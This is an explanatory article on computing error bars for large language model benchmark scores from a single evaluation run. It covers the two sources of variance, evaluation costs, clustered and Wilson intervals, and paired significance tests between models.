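# Error bars for large model evaluations that are run only once

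## What one evaluation run measures and what repeating it costs

A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks, with a scoring rule, that researchers use to measure what an artificial intelligence model can do. These may be exam items, programming problems or long jobs such as repairing a fault in a software project. In the long jobs, the model works as an agent, reading files, calling tools and revising its approach over many steps before it submits a result. Papers that introduce a benchmark usually print one score per model, and readers rank the models by those scores. When the models are large, researchers have often run each one only once, because a second run costs as much as the first.

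Running the evaluation again, or using other questions of the same kind, would have produced somewhat different scores. Error bars are ranges drawn around a score to show how large such differences are likely to be. A single run provides enough information to compute one part of this uncertainty, but almost none about another part.

### From answers to a score

A question here is any single test item, whether a multiple-choice problem or an agent task that takes an hour. The evaluator sends each question to the model with a fixed prompt and fixed settings, then applies a scoring rule to the output. The simplest rule gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, which documents the testing firm Artificial Analysis' procedure, also includes more complex rules. On an office automation benchmark, a task earns the percentage of its objectives that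 the model completed, or zero if the model broke any of the task's prohibitions. On a benchmark about long documents, a second model grades each answer against a list of criteria, and the answer counts only if it meets all of them. The benchmark score is the average of the question scores.

In one run, a model attempts every question once. Artificial Analysis runs four of the nine benchmarks in its main index once, three of them three times and two of them five times, and it averages all the attempts when there are several runs. Benchmarks with fewer questions mostly get more runs. For example, a physics set with 40 questions gets five runs and a knowledge test with 3,000 gets one. But a set of 91 long office tasks also gets only one.

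Every run produces question-level results, which are the model's scores on each question, even if the evaluator publishes only the average. Two models that each answer 310 of 500 questions correctly both score 62%, whether they solved the same 310 questions or have as few as 120 in common.

The 62% score depends partly on which 500 questions were drawn. If the model were scored on many fresh sets of 500 questions of the same kind, the scores would scatter around a central value, and their standard deviation would measure how widely. A standard error is an estimate of that standard deviation, which a statistician can often make without repeating the evaluation. A confidence interval uses the standard error to give a range. If the standard error is 2 percentage points, the usual 95% interval extends about two standard errors to each side of the score, from 58% to 66%. The 95% means that, over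 many repetitions, 95% of the intervals built this way would contain the true value.

Both definitions depend on what we imagine repeating. Variance is the square of the standard deviation. Question-sampling variance is the variance in scores we would see if we drew new questions of the same kind. Run-to-run variance is the variance we would see if we gave the same model the same 500 questions again. The two have different causes and usually different sizes, so an error bar is ambiguous unless the evaluator states which repetition it refers to.

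Whether to use the fixed-benchmark or the question-population reading depends partly on the claim being made. Under the fixed-benchmark reading, the score describes performance on only the benchmark's questions, so their selection adds no uncertainty. The question-population reading treats those questions as a sample from a larger set of possible questions and the score as evidence about that set. Someone who says that a model "is better at coding" because it did better on 500 coding problems is using the question-population reading, whether or not they realize it.

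### What could have made the score different

*Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a post published through the machine learning conference ICLR, criticizes evaluators for often treating language models as deterministic functions. It lists random text generation, hardware, the environment and the evaluation procedure as sources of variability. A full list also includes the questions, the harness (the software, prompts and tools used to run and score the model) and, for a newly trained model, the random seed of its training.

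| What could have differed | How it affects the score | Does a repeated run vary it? |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of questions | Other questions of the same kind may suit the model better or worse | No |
| Random text generation | The model draws each piece of text at random from the probabilities it has computed | Yes |
| Numerical differences between servers | Rounding depends on the hardware and on how a server groups requests | Yes, if hardware or load changes |
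| An agent's surroundings | Websites change, tools crash, providers limit traffic | Yes, if they are live |
| Prompt and harness | Wording, tools, step limits and effort settings help some models more than others | No |
| A model used as judge | The judge's verdicts contain randomness, and each judge has its own leanings | Only the randomness, and only if the judge grades again |
| Training seed | It sets the starting weights and the order of the training data | No, that takes a new training |

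Evaluators can turn off the deliberate randomness in text generation by setting the "temperature" to zero, which makes the model always choose the most probable next piece of text. Artificial Analysis uses zero for models that do not reason at length before answering and 0.6 for those that do, unless the developer recommends another value. Even at zero temperature, a run is not exactly repeatable, because computers round after each arithmetic step, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. When two continuations are almost equally probable, this small change can alter which one the model chooses, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that choice. In an agent task, a one-word difference early in the run can lead the model to repair the program in a different way.

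Providers also introduce cruder differences. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) lists several that arose during a large public comparison of AI agents. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, could by default answer one call with a model stored in 4-bit numbers and the next with an 8-bit version. When an agent hit a provider's traffic limit and failed silently, the scoring software counted the failure as a wrong answer. Repeated runs would expose some of this as scatter, but they can also mislead. On the day a newer version of the model DeepSeek R1 was released, the provider Together AI began serving it under the old name. Runs before and after that change would measure two different models, and the gap between their scores would look like noise.

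Repeating an evaluation doesn't show how much the harness affects the score, because every run uses the same harness. Kapoor and colleagues ran the same models through software built for a particular benchmark and through a general-purpose alternative. On a 50-task coding benchmark, the specialised software gave the higher score in 11 of 12 comparisons. The harness can also favour one family of models. On a web-browsing benchmark, Claude models did better with one browsing tool and OpenAI's models with another. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a study of coding agents, found that the ranking of the agents reversed when the underlying model changed, and concluded that an evaluation should name both the agent and the model it tested. Repetition doesn't show the effect of effort settings either. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* page, that model scores 43 on the firm's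 index at low effort and 57 at maximum effort, and ten runs at low effort would give a very precise estimate of only the lower score.

Repeating an evaluation captures only part of the variation that comes from using a model as judge. For its office tasks, Artificial Analysis assigns each pass-or-fail check to one of three judge models and uses the same judge for that check in every run. This keeps the comparison between the evaluated models fair, but rerunning the evaluation can't show how the other two judges would have decided.

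The training seed matters mainly to researchers who train the models they test. If a new training method beats an old one by a point, the difference may be due to the seed, and the only way to find out is to repeat the training with different seeds. A paper that tests a finished commercial model makes a claim about that one model, so variation between training seeds doesn't affect the claim.

### Why papers run each model once

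Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 testing 9 models on 9 agent benchmarks, with 21,730 separate attempts at tasks. Some benchmarks cost thousands of dollars per model, so they had to rely on single runs without confidence intervals for most of their evaluations. They left one model out of one benchmark because they estimated that running it would cost about $20,000.

*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, an April 2026 post by the EvalEval Coalition, which maintains a shared format for evaluation results, lists this bill alongside others. It puts the cost of eight runs instead of one at about $320,000, up from $40,000. This figure is the cost of one run multiplied by eight, and the post does not derive the number eight from any target precision. The post also cites an "independent reproduction" at $46,000. That figure comes from *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026),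 which added up the cost of 242 runs on the same leaderboard, including some added after the leaderboard's paper appeared. The total confirms the bill, at about $190 per run on average, but nobody had repeated the experiment.

Prices vary greatly around the average, depending on the model, the harness and the length of the tasks. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives newer prices, taken in June 2026 from a public leaderboard that runs recent models through one open-source agent.

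| Benchmark | What one run covers | Cost of one run | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 data-analysis tasks | $0.19 to $77 | *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* |
| GAIA | Questions that need web search and reasoning | $7.80 to $2,829 | *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 software repairs | $715 to $935 | Shi and colleagues |
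| SWE-bench Multimodal | 517 software tasks | $641 to $2,270 | Shi and colleagues |
| MLE-bench | 75 machine learning competitions | about $5,500 | *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* |
| PaperBench | 20 research papers to replicate | about $9,500 | *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* |

One PaperBench run costs about $8,000 for the agent's model calls and another $1,320 for grading by a second model, so eight runs of one agent would cost about $75,000. In some scientific benchmarks, the evaluation itself consists of training a model. Assessing one new model design once on The Well, a collection of physics simulations, takes about 960 hours on an H100 processor, or $2,400. Repeating that evaluation with new seeds varies the training seed, but the evaluator has to pay for the training again.

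Providers' usage limits can also make repeated runs difficult. Kapoor and colleagues report that Anthropic by default capped spending at $5,000 a month even for customers on its highest tier, and that rate limits can force evaluators to run tests one after another. Artificial Analysis measured an average of 19.2 minutes per task for GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, so running 500 such tasks in sequence would take almost a week.

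Some papers add a statistical argument to the financial one. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a benchmark in which models operate a computer, runs each model once, as its predecessor OSWorld did. It suggests that OSWorld did so because a run can cost thousands of dollars and because, with more than 300 independent tasks, the score should vary little from run to run. The second reason is partly right, since good and bad luck on separate tasks partly cancel in the average. However, it gives no figure for the variation that remains between runs, and a single run cannot provide one.

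Cost can limit repetition even when each run is fairly cheap, if the experiment has many combinations to test. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) repeated some combinations of benchmark, agent and method but ran 15 only once. Running every combination three times would have taken 96 runs and cost about $7,500, or less than $80 per run.

The price of a given level of performance is falling fast, which might seem to solve the problem. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, found that the cost of reaching a given level of performance on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. At this rate, a run that costs $1,000 today would cost less than $80 in a year for the same performance. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of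 AI agents in robotics, reports that on one set of simulated manipulation tasks Claude Opus 5 reached 91% at about $60 per task, and Opus 5.5 reached 99.2% at $18.

Benchmark papers, though, seldom hold performance fixed. They test the newest models, often at high effort, on tasks that earlier models could not do. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also documents the fall in prices, but finds that the cost of running benchmarks has not fallen with them. In late 2026, a task in the Artificial Analysis index cost an average of $6.24 with GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort and, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* page, $10.85 with that model.

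### A benchmark with 20 models

As a hypothetical example, researchers have written a benchmark of 500 questions and want to compare 20 models on it. One run costs $1,000 per model, or $2 per question. That is slightly more than Shi and colleagues report for the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, and much less than the strongest models cost per task on the Artificial Analysis index. Real prices would differ between models, but a uniform price keeps the arithmetic simple.

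Running all 20 models once costs $20,000, and running them five times costs $100,000. For the additional $80,000, the researchers would get 40,000 more answers to the same 500 questions, through the same harness. They would learn a lot about run-to-run variance but nothing about how the models would do on other questions. The same $80,000 would pay for running all 20 models once on four more benchmarks of this size and price, which is a strong reason to run each model only once if a group wants its paper to have broad coverage.

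## The error bar that a single run already provides

When the researchers run 20 models once each, they get 20 scores, each based on 500 question-level results. They can compute a standard error for each score from the spread of its results, without running the models again. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains how to do this for language models, using formulas long used in other experimental sciences.

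### From question scores to a standard error

Miller adopts the question-population reading and assumes that the benchmark's N questions are independent random draws. The score is then an average of N independent numbers, and the variance of such an average is the variance of a single number divided by N. Nobody knows the variance of a single number, but the spread of the N question scores around their average estimates it:

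standard error = √(s² / N), where s² = Σ(question score − average score)² / (N − 1)

According to the central limit theorem, the average of many independent draws approximately follows a normal, bell-shaped distribution. About 95% of that distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre, so the usual 95% interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

If every question scores 0 or 1, the spread depends only on the score. With a share p of correct answers, s² is almost exactly p(1 − p), and the formula becomes:

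standard error = √(p(1 − p) / N)

For a model that scores 70% on 500 questions, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) = 0.0205, or about 2.0 percentage points. The 95% interval is about ±4 points, from 66% to 74%. Readers can calculate this from a published score and the number of questions. With the same number of questions, the standard error would be 2.2 points for a score of 50% and 1.3 points for a score of 90%. Halving the standard error would take four times as many questions.

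The short formula is wrong for benchmarks that give partial credit. If each of 500 office tasks earned 70% of its points, the scores would not differ and the standard error would be zero, but the short formula would still give 2.0 points. Miller found that the report on Meta's Llama 3 models used the short formula even for fractional scores, so its intervals tended to be too wide. The general formula needs the question-level results, which is one reason to keep them.

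### Two sources of variance in one number

For each question, a model has an expected score, which is the average it would reach over endless attempts. A single attempt lands above or below that value by luck. Question-sampling variance comes from differences in the expected score between questions, and run-to-run variance comes from the luck. If the evaluator runs the benchmark R times and averages the results, the variance of the score is:

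(question-sampling variance + run-to-run variance / R) / N

Both variances inside the brackets are for a single question, and dividing by N converts them to the scale of the benchmark score. Repeating the run averages out the luck on each question but doesn't change the first term.

Suppose that the model with 70% accuracy has a question-sampling variance of 0.16 and a run-to-run variance of 0.05. They add up to 0.21, which is also 0.7 × 0.3. When every score is 0 or 1, the two variances always add up to p(1 − p), where p is the model's average accuracy, however the total divides between them. If x is the probability that the model solves a given question, the run-to-run variance is the average of x(1 − x) over all questions, and the question-sampling variance is the variance of x. These sum to p(1 − p).

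A single run is therefore enough for a valid error bar under the question-population reading, provided the questions are independent and numerous. Each of the 500 results differs from the average partly because questions vary in difficulty and partly because the model's answers vary from run to run. The spread of the results already includes both sources of variation, so adding an allowance for run-to-run variance would count it twice.

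Other authors use the same split under different names. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared large numbers of model pairs. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on 99 programming problems. NIST, the US standards agency, summarises its own report in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*.

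| Source | Question-sampling variance | Run-to-run variance |
|---|---|---|
| Miller | Variance of the conditional mean | Mean conditional variance |
| Wang | Data noise | Prediction noise |
| Zhou and colleagues | Epistemic component | Aleatoric component |
| NIST | Between-question component | Within-question component |

The single-run standard error measures the sum of the two, which Wang calls "total noise". When a paper reports only "noise" or "variance", readers have to work out which of the three it means.

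### Whether the questions count as a sample

Under the fixed-benchmark reading, the standard error has no question-sampling term. For one run in the example it is √(0.05 / 500), or 1.0 point, so the simple formula gives an error bar twice as wide as it should be. NIST calls accuracy on the fixed set of questions "benchmark accuracy" and accuracy on the population of questions "generalized accuracy". In its analysis of GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the simple interval was valid for generalized accuracy but much too wide for benchmark accuracy.

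The researchers could not have found the 1.0-point figure from one run. A model that always solves the same 350 questions and always fails the other 150 can produce the same number of ones and zeros as a model that has a 70% chance on every question. On a rerun, the first model would score exactly 70% again, while the second model's score would vary with a standard error of 2.0 points. One run therefore gives only an approximate upper limit on the fixed-benchmark standard error, and the true value can lie anywhere between zero and that limit. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, states more generally that an evaluator can learn only the first n moments of the distribution of success probabilities from n runs. If x is a question's success probability, these moments are the averages of x, x² and so on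 up to xⁿ. One run gives the average of x, but the run-to-run variance also depends on the average of x², so estimating it takes at least two attempts per question.

Ye argues that the fixed-benchmark reading is right for reporting performance on a published benchmark or for auditing a fixed collection of items. Anyone who repeated the evaluation would use the same problems, so differences in difficulty between them are not sampling noise. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025) considers models that sort abstracts for a systematic review of medical or scientific literature. Once a model has classified every abstract for a review and the correct answers are known, the results cover the whole population of interest, and anyone who still reports a confidence interval has to explain what population it refers to.

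The assumption of random draws is also doubtful for many benchmarks. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluation, cites a review of 445 benchmark articles in which Bean and colleagues found that 27% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on convenience sampling, meaning the use of items that were easy to get. Some authors select questions by how models perform on them. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes the mathematics platform MathArena, whose Apex set consists of 12 competition problems that none of the models tested during its construction had solved. It is hard to say what population Apex represents, other than problems that the models of August 2025 could not solve. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge a milder form of this problem in their own data, which they drew from the most recent problems on a website. They therefore call the question-population reading an idealisation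 and report both readings.

Wang takes the opposite view to Ye for most benchmarks. He accepts treating the questions as fixed when the goal is to master a particular list, such as the published questions of a driving test, or to solve specific open problems. Otherwise, people use a benchmark to learn about an underlying ability. Suppose one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52. Even if a rerun would reproduce both scores exactly, the gap is weak evidence that the second model is better, because each model's count would typically move by about five with different questions.

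The choice of reading greatly affects how often an interval contains the value readers care about. Zhou and colleagues simulated 1,000 evaluations for each of three artificial models based on real ones. Their nominal 95% intervals for the fixed benchmark contained the average for the wider population of questions only 12% to 48% of the time. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, therefore recommends treating intervals based only on reruns as lower bounds on the uncertainty. He quotes OpenAI, which resamples attempts at the same problems for its system cards and warns that this "can lead to overly tight confidence intervals".

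Question-sampling variance belongs in the error bar even when the questions may not be a random sample. Choosing questions for convenience or filtering them can bias a score in ways that no standard error measures, but the score would still have changed with other questions. The single-run standard error is the appropriate starting point for the broader conclusions that most benchmark papers draw, and it is conservative for a reader interested only in those 500 questions.

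### How much more runs can gain for one score

The variance formula also limits what repetition can achieve under the question-population reading. With endless runs, the run-to-run term disappears and the question-sampling term remains. The variance of a single run is therefore larger than the lowest variance that repetition can reach by this factor:

(question-sampling variance + run-to-run variance) / question-sampling variance

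Zhou and colleagues call this the variance ceiling. In the example it is 0.21 / 0.16 = 1.31. Unlimited runs would reduce the standard error from 2.05 to 1.79 points and the interval from ±4.0 to ±3.5. Five runs per model would give ±3.6. The researchers could match the precision of unlimited runs on 500 questions by running each model once on 656 questions. At $2 per question, the extra 156 would add $312 per model, and someone would also have to write and check them.

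The ceiling is higher when models solve many questions only some of the time. In Miller's example, success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the question-sampling variance is 1/12, the run-to-run variance is 1/6, and the ceiling is 3. Compared with a single run, two runs reduce the variance by a third, four by half, and six by five-ninths. Real benchmarks can have much lower ceilings. Zhou and colleagues measured a median ceiling of 1.34 on their programming problems.

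Under the fixed-benchmark reading, luck is the only source of uncertainty, so there is no such limit on how much repetition can help. Five runs would cut the standard error in the example from 1.0 to 0.45 points, and enough further runs would bring it arbitrarily close to zero. Repetition can also help more when comparing two models on the same questions, because much of the effect of question difficulty is common to both scores and cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

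Evaluators who repeat a run can still compute the wrong error bar. If the researchers treated five runs of 500 questions as 2,500 independent answers, the simple formula would give a standard error of 0.9 points. That is about half the correct value for the question-population reading (1.84 points) and twice the correct value for the fixed-benchmark reading (0.45 points). Zhou and colleagues found errors of about this size, in both directions, in their data. The correct method for the question-population reading is to average the five attempts at each question and then apply the general formula to the 500 averages.

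### Questions that belong together

The simple formula also fails when questions are related. Reading tests often have many questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage tends to get several of them wrong. Ten such questions contain less information than ten independent ones, so the simple standard error is too small.

Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which social scientists developed for data of this kind. For every pair of questions from the same group, the evaluator multiplies one question's deviation from the average score by the other's. The evaluator then sums these products, counting each pair in both orders, divides by N², adds the result to the square of the simple standard error, and takes the square root. If a model tends to get the questions in a group right or wrong together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.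 Miller applied both methods to results from Anthropic's models.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Simple standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 passages | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 problems, each in several languages | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

The standard errors are in points. With a ratio of 3.05, DROP's 9,622 questions give about as much precision as 1,030 independent questions. An evaluator can correct for clustering after a single run, without running the model again, as long as they have recorded which group each question belongs to.

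Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect by repeatedly drawing sets of 100 questions from GSM-Symbolic, which contains many variants of each school mathematics problem. When each question came from a different template, the scores of a small mathematics model had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With ten variants from each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. The simple 95% interval stayed about the same width, so the share of intervals that contained the true score fell from 99% to 51%.

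The design effect, a formula from survey research, gives a rough correction. With m questions per group, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between questions in the same group. If the 500 questions in the example came in 50 groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1, the factor would be 1.9, and the standard error would rise from 2.0 to 2.8 points.

Clustered methods need a reasonable number of groups, and SWE-bench Verified takes its 500 software repairs from only 12 repositories. Qiu drew sets of 40 tasks from a few repositories at a time and calculated intervals by resampling whole repositories, which is closely related to using clustered standard errors. With eight repositories, 91% of the intervals contained the score on the full benchmark. With two, 53% did, and with one, none did, because a single repository contains no information about differences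 between repositories. Qiu instead estimated the correlation from ten earlier public submissions to the same benchmark and used it to widen the simple intervals, which brought coverage to 94–95%. A group with only one run could do the same wherever earlier question-level results are public.

### Small benchmarks and extreme scores

The normal curve is a good approximation for 350 correct answers out of 500, but many demanding benchmarks are much smaller. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the usual interval on simulated evaluations. They drew 100 true success rates evenly between 0 and 1, and for each rate they generated 200 sets of results each for 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. At 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate in 92.5% of cases, and it did worse on smaller sets. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the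 observed results thousands of times, had the same weakness, because resampling cannot produce outcomes missing from the data.

The failure is easy to see on a competition with 30 problems, such as AIME 2026 on MathArena. If a model solves 27, its score is 90% with a standard error of 5.5 points, and the usual interval runs from 79% to 101%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval. The usual method calculates one standard error from the observed score, while the Wilson method calculates one for each possible true rate and includes that rate if the observed score is within 1.96 standard errors of it. With 30 problems, a true rate of 74.4% has a standard error of 8.0 points, so a score of 90% is just within 1.96 standard errors, and 74.4% is the lower limit. The upper limit is 96.5%. The interval extends further below 90% than above it because there is more room below.

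Bowyer and colleagues also recommend a Bayesian interval, which first assumes that all success rates are equally likely and then updates that assumption using the observed successes and failures. Both intervals had close to the stated coverage even on small sets, and standard software calculates them in a line or two of code. A third method, the Clopper–Pearson interval, guarantees at least the stated coverage but is usually wider than necessary.

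When the questions were few and related, the simple and clustered intervals both performed poorly, and only a Bayesian model of the groups reached the right coverage. The test favoured the Bayesian model because the simulated data came from the same kind of model with the same starting assumptions. When Bowyer and colleagues changed the distribution of true rates, the Bayesian intervals generally still covered at least as well as the usual ones.

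They agree that the usual interval is generally adequate when its assumptions hold, but they set no number of questions above which it becomes safe. For 350 correct answers out of 500, the Wilson interval is 65.8% to 73.9%, almost the same as the usual 66.0% to 74.0%. The Wilson interval takes no more computation, so an evaluator can use it for a benchmark of any size with independent right-or-wrong questions. It doesn't make small benchmarks precise, though. *Beyond Benchmarks* warns that MathArena's proof competitions, with 6 to 12 problems each, can track the field's progress but cannot reliably rank models.

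The usual formula is most misleading when the score is zero. If a model fails all 50 attempts at a set of tasks, the standard error is √(0 × 1 / 50) = 0, as if the result were certain. A model with a true success rate of p would fail 50 independent attempts with probability (1 − p)⁵⁰. This falls to 5% when p is 5.8%, so the one-sided 95% upper bound is about 6%. A common shortcut estimates this bound by dividing 3 by the number of attempts. Two-sided intervals put only 2.5% in each tail, which raises the upper limit to about 7% here, so a paper needs to state which it uses. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a benchmark of advice from language models, gives a two-sided Wilson upper limit of 5.6% for a failure that did not occur in 65 responses.

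Which tasks the 6% bound applies to depends on how the attempts were spread. If the model failed once on each of 50 independently chosen tasks, the bound holds for similar tasks too. Ten failures on each of five tasks support it only for those five, because the model might be able to do a sixth.

### Why a lower temperature does not help

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to shrink the error bar. Doing so removes most of the randomness from text generation, but it can also increase the variance that comes from sampling questions. In Miller's example, a model answers true-or-false questions, and at normal temperature its chances of answering correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At zero temperature, it always gives its more probable answer, so each chance above one half becomes 1 and each chance below one half becomes 0. The run-to-run variance falls from 1/6 to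 zero, but the question-sampling variance rises from 1/12 to 1/4, so the total stays at 1/4.

The total variance is 1/4 in both cases, so the single-run standard error does not change. More runs could reduce the variance towards 1/12 at normal temperature, but would leave it at 1/4 at zero temperature. Wang observed a similar shift on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, when measuring the noise in differences between models. Run-to-run variance was larger at a temperature of 0.8 and question-sampling variance was larger at 0.2, but the total was about the same.

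A lower temperature can also change the score itself. In Miller's other example, the model's chances of answering correctly are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, and its average score is 67%. At zero temperature, the model correctly answers every question where its chance was above 1/2. Three quarters of the questions meet this condition, so the score rises to 75%.

Under the fixed-benchmark reading, lowering the temperature reduces the uncertainty, but the score then describes the model at that lower temperature. If people use the model at a higher temperature, the score is a more precise measurement of something other than the performance they get. Miller recommends keeping the temperature at the value of interest and reducing luck by averaging several attempts or, for single-token answers, by using the model's probabilities directly.

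## Comparing many models that were each run once

Each of the 20 models in the example has a score, and at 70% accuracy the 95% interval around it is about ±4 points. Readers of a results table mostly want to know whether one model is better than another. Many check whether the two intervals overlap, which often gives the wrong answer. The question-level results allow a much better check without running the models again.

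### Why overlapping intervals mislead

Suppose first that the researchers had given two models separate sets of 500 questions. The errors of the two scores would be independent, so their variances would add, and the standard error of the difference would be √(2.05² + 2.05²) = 2.9 points. By convention, a difference is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, because two equally good models would differ by more than that in only 5% of repetitions. Here the threshold is 5.7 points, but the two intervals overlap until the scores are about 8 points apart. Someone who judged by overlap would therefore dismiss a gap of 7 points, even though it is significant.

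Nicholls (2016), in *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 2*, reports informal polls in which most scientists made this mistake. Narrower intervals would partly fix it. *Contrasting Diversity Values* found that checking whether 84% intervals overlap closely matches a test at the 5% level. In the example, 84% intervals stop overlapping when the scores are 5.8 points apart.

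That fix still assumes independent errors, but all models on a benchmark usually answer the same questions. Nicholls describes two methods that score 5.0 and 4.0 on average, each with an error bar of ±1.0. If the errors were independent, the difference would not be significant. But suppose both averages come from the same ten test cases and the first method won on every one. Two equally good methods would produce that result about once in a thousand times. When two error bars come from the same data and have the same size, any difference between the scores could be significant. If the intervals of two models don't overlap, however, the difference is significant regardless of how their errors are related.

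### Comparing answers question by question

A paired comparison subtracts one model's score from the other's on every question and then treats the N differences like the scores of a single model:

standard error of the difference = √(s² / N), where s² is now the variance of the differences

A hard question lowers both models' scores, and subtracting one model's score from the other's on each question removes this shared effect. The variance of the differences equals the sum of the two models' variances minus twice their covariance, which measures how much they succeed and fail on the same questions.

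With right-or-wrong scoring, the difference is zero wherever both models succeed or both fail, so only the disagreements matter. If model A alone solves b questions and model B alone solves c, the scores differ by (b − c) / N and the standard error is:

√(b + c − (b − c)² / N) / N

Suppose two models with 70% accuracy disagree on 66 of the 500 questions, and each is right on 33 of them. The standard error of their difference is √66 / 500, or 1.6 points, compared with 2.9 for the unpaired calculation. The threshold for significance falls from 5.7 to 3.2 points, a net lead of 16 questions. This calculation needs only one run of each model because, as with a single score, the standard error already accounts for both the choice of questions and the randomness in the run.

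The published averages are not enough. If two models each solve 310 of 500 questions, the standard error of their difference could be anything from 0 to 3.9 points, depending on how many of the same questions they solve. Miller therefore asks papers to print the difference, its standard error and the correlation between the question scores for each pair of models. With the correlation, readers can calculate the paired standard error from the two single ones:

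√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × correlation)

In the example, the correlation is 0.69. Miller illustrates the method with two invented models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Dreadnought wins by about 3 points on two benchmarks and loses by 2.5 points on a third. Only the loss is significant, because its standard error is 0.7 points, while the wins have standard errors of about 2 points. If questions come in related groups, the evaluator can use clustered standard errors for the differences.

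### The sign test and McNemar's test

Two older tests use the same information. The sign test ignores the questions on which the models agree and treats every disagreement as a coin toss, since each of two equally good models should win about half of them. McNemar's test, which Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, call the standard paired test for classifiers, approximates the coin tosses with a normal distribution:

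z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

A z value beyond ±1.96 is significant. If A wins 41 of the 66 disagreements and B wins 25, z is 16 / √66 = 1.97. Apart from the small term (b − c)² / N, z is the score difference divided by its standard error. Wang shows that bootstrapping the questions gives practically the same answer.

When two models disagree on only a few questions, the evaluator can calculate the coin-toss probabilities exactly. Six disagreements that all favour the same model are enough for significance, because two equally good models would produce a 6–0 split, in one direction or the other, with probability 2/64, or about 3%. On 500 questions, this is a lead of only 1.2 percentage points.

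The exact McNemar test is stricter than it needs to be. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compared several versions of the test in 9,595 settings with 10 to 100 pairs of outcomes. At the 5% level, the exact test gave a false positive only 2% of the time on average. The normal approximation's false positive rate exceeded 5% in 29% of the settings, but was never higher than 5.4%. The rate for a "mid-p" version, which counts the observed outcome at half its probability, never exceeded 5%, and this version detected real differences almost as often as the approximation. In one of the paper's medical examples, 16 patients changed in one direction and 6 in the other. The exact test gives a p-value of 0.053 and the mid-p test gives 0.035, so only the mid-p result is significant at the 5% level.

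### What more runs add to a comparison

The variance of the difference between two models' scores also has a question-sampling part and a run-to-run part. Pairing the scores by question removes much of the question-sampling part, because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. The run-to-run part remains in full, because random variation in one model's answers to a given question is independent of the variation in the other's.

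In the example, each model has a question-sampling variance of 0.16 and a run-to-run variance of 0.05. If the correlation between their success rates on individual questions is 0.9, the question-sampling part of the variance of their difference is 0.16 + 0.16 − 2 × 0.9 × 0.16 = 0.032, and the run-to-run part is 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10. Their sum, 0.132, corresponds to the 66 disagreements in 500 questions.

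Unlimited repetition would leave only the 0.032, about a quarter of the original variance, and would halve the standard error of the difference from 1.6 to 0.8 points. The variance of a single score could fall only by a factor of 1.31. The researchers might reasonably decide that five runs per model are not worth paying for to estimate each model's accuracy, but are worth it to separate two close competitors, because they would reduce the standard error of the difference to 1.0 point.

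This gain depends heavily on the correlation. If the correlation were 0.5, the question-sampling part would be 0.16, and unlimited repetition would reduce the variance only by a factor of 1.6. Researchers who run each model once can estimate the total variance but not how much of it comes from question sampling, so they can't tell how much they would gain from more runs.

Under the fixed-benchmark reading, where the reader cares only about these 500 questions, only the run-to-run variance counts, and the standard error is √(0.10 / 500) = 1.4 points. The paired standard error from single runs, 1.6 points, is only slightly too large. For a single score, the corresponding error bar was twice as wide as it should have been.

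Wang calculates the combined effect for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. At 50% accuracy, two models need to differ by 11 points to be told apart in an unpaired comparison of single runs. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging over many runs reduces it to between 2 and 4.

### A rule of thumb for published scores

Readers who have only a table of averages can't calculate a paired standard error. As a rule of thumb, Wang proposes treating the paired standard error of a difference as about equal to the standard error of one model's score. A difference is then significant if one model's score lies outside the other's 95% interval. In the example, the rule gives a standard error of 2.05 points instead of 1.6 and a threshold of 4.0 points instead of 3.2, so it is somewhat too cautious.

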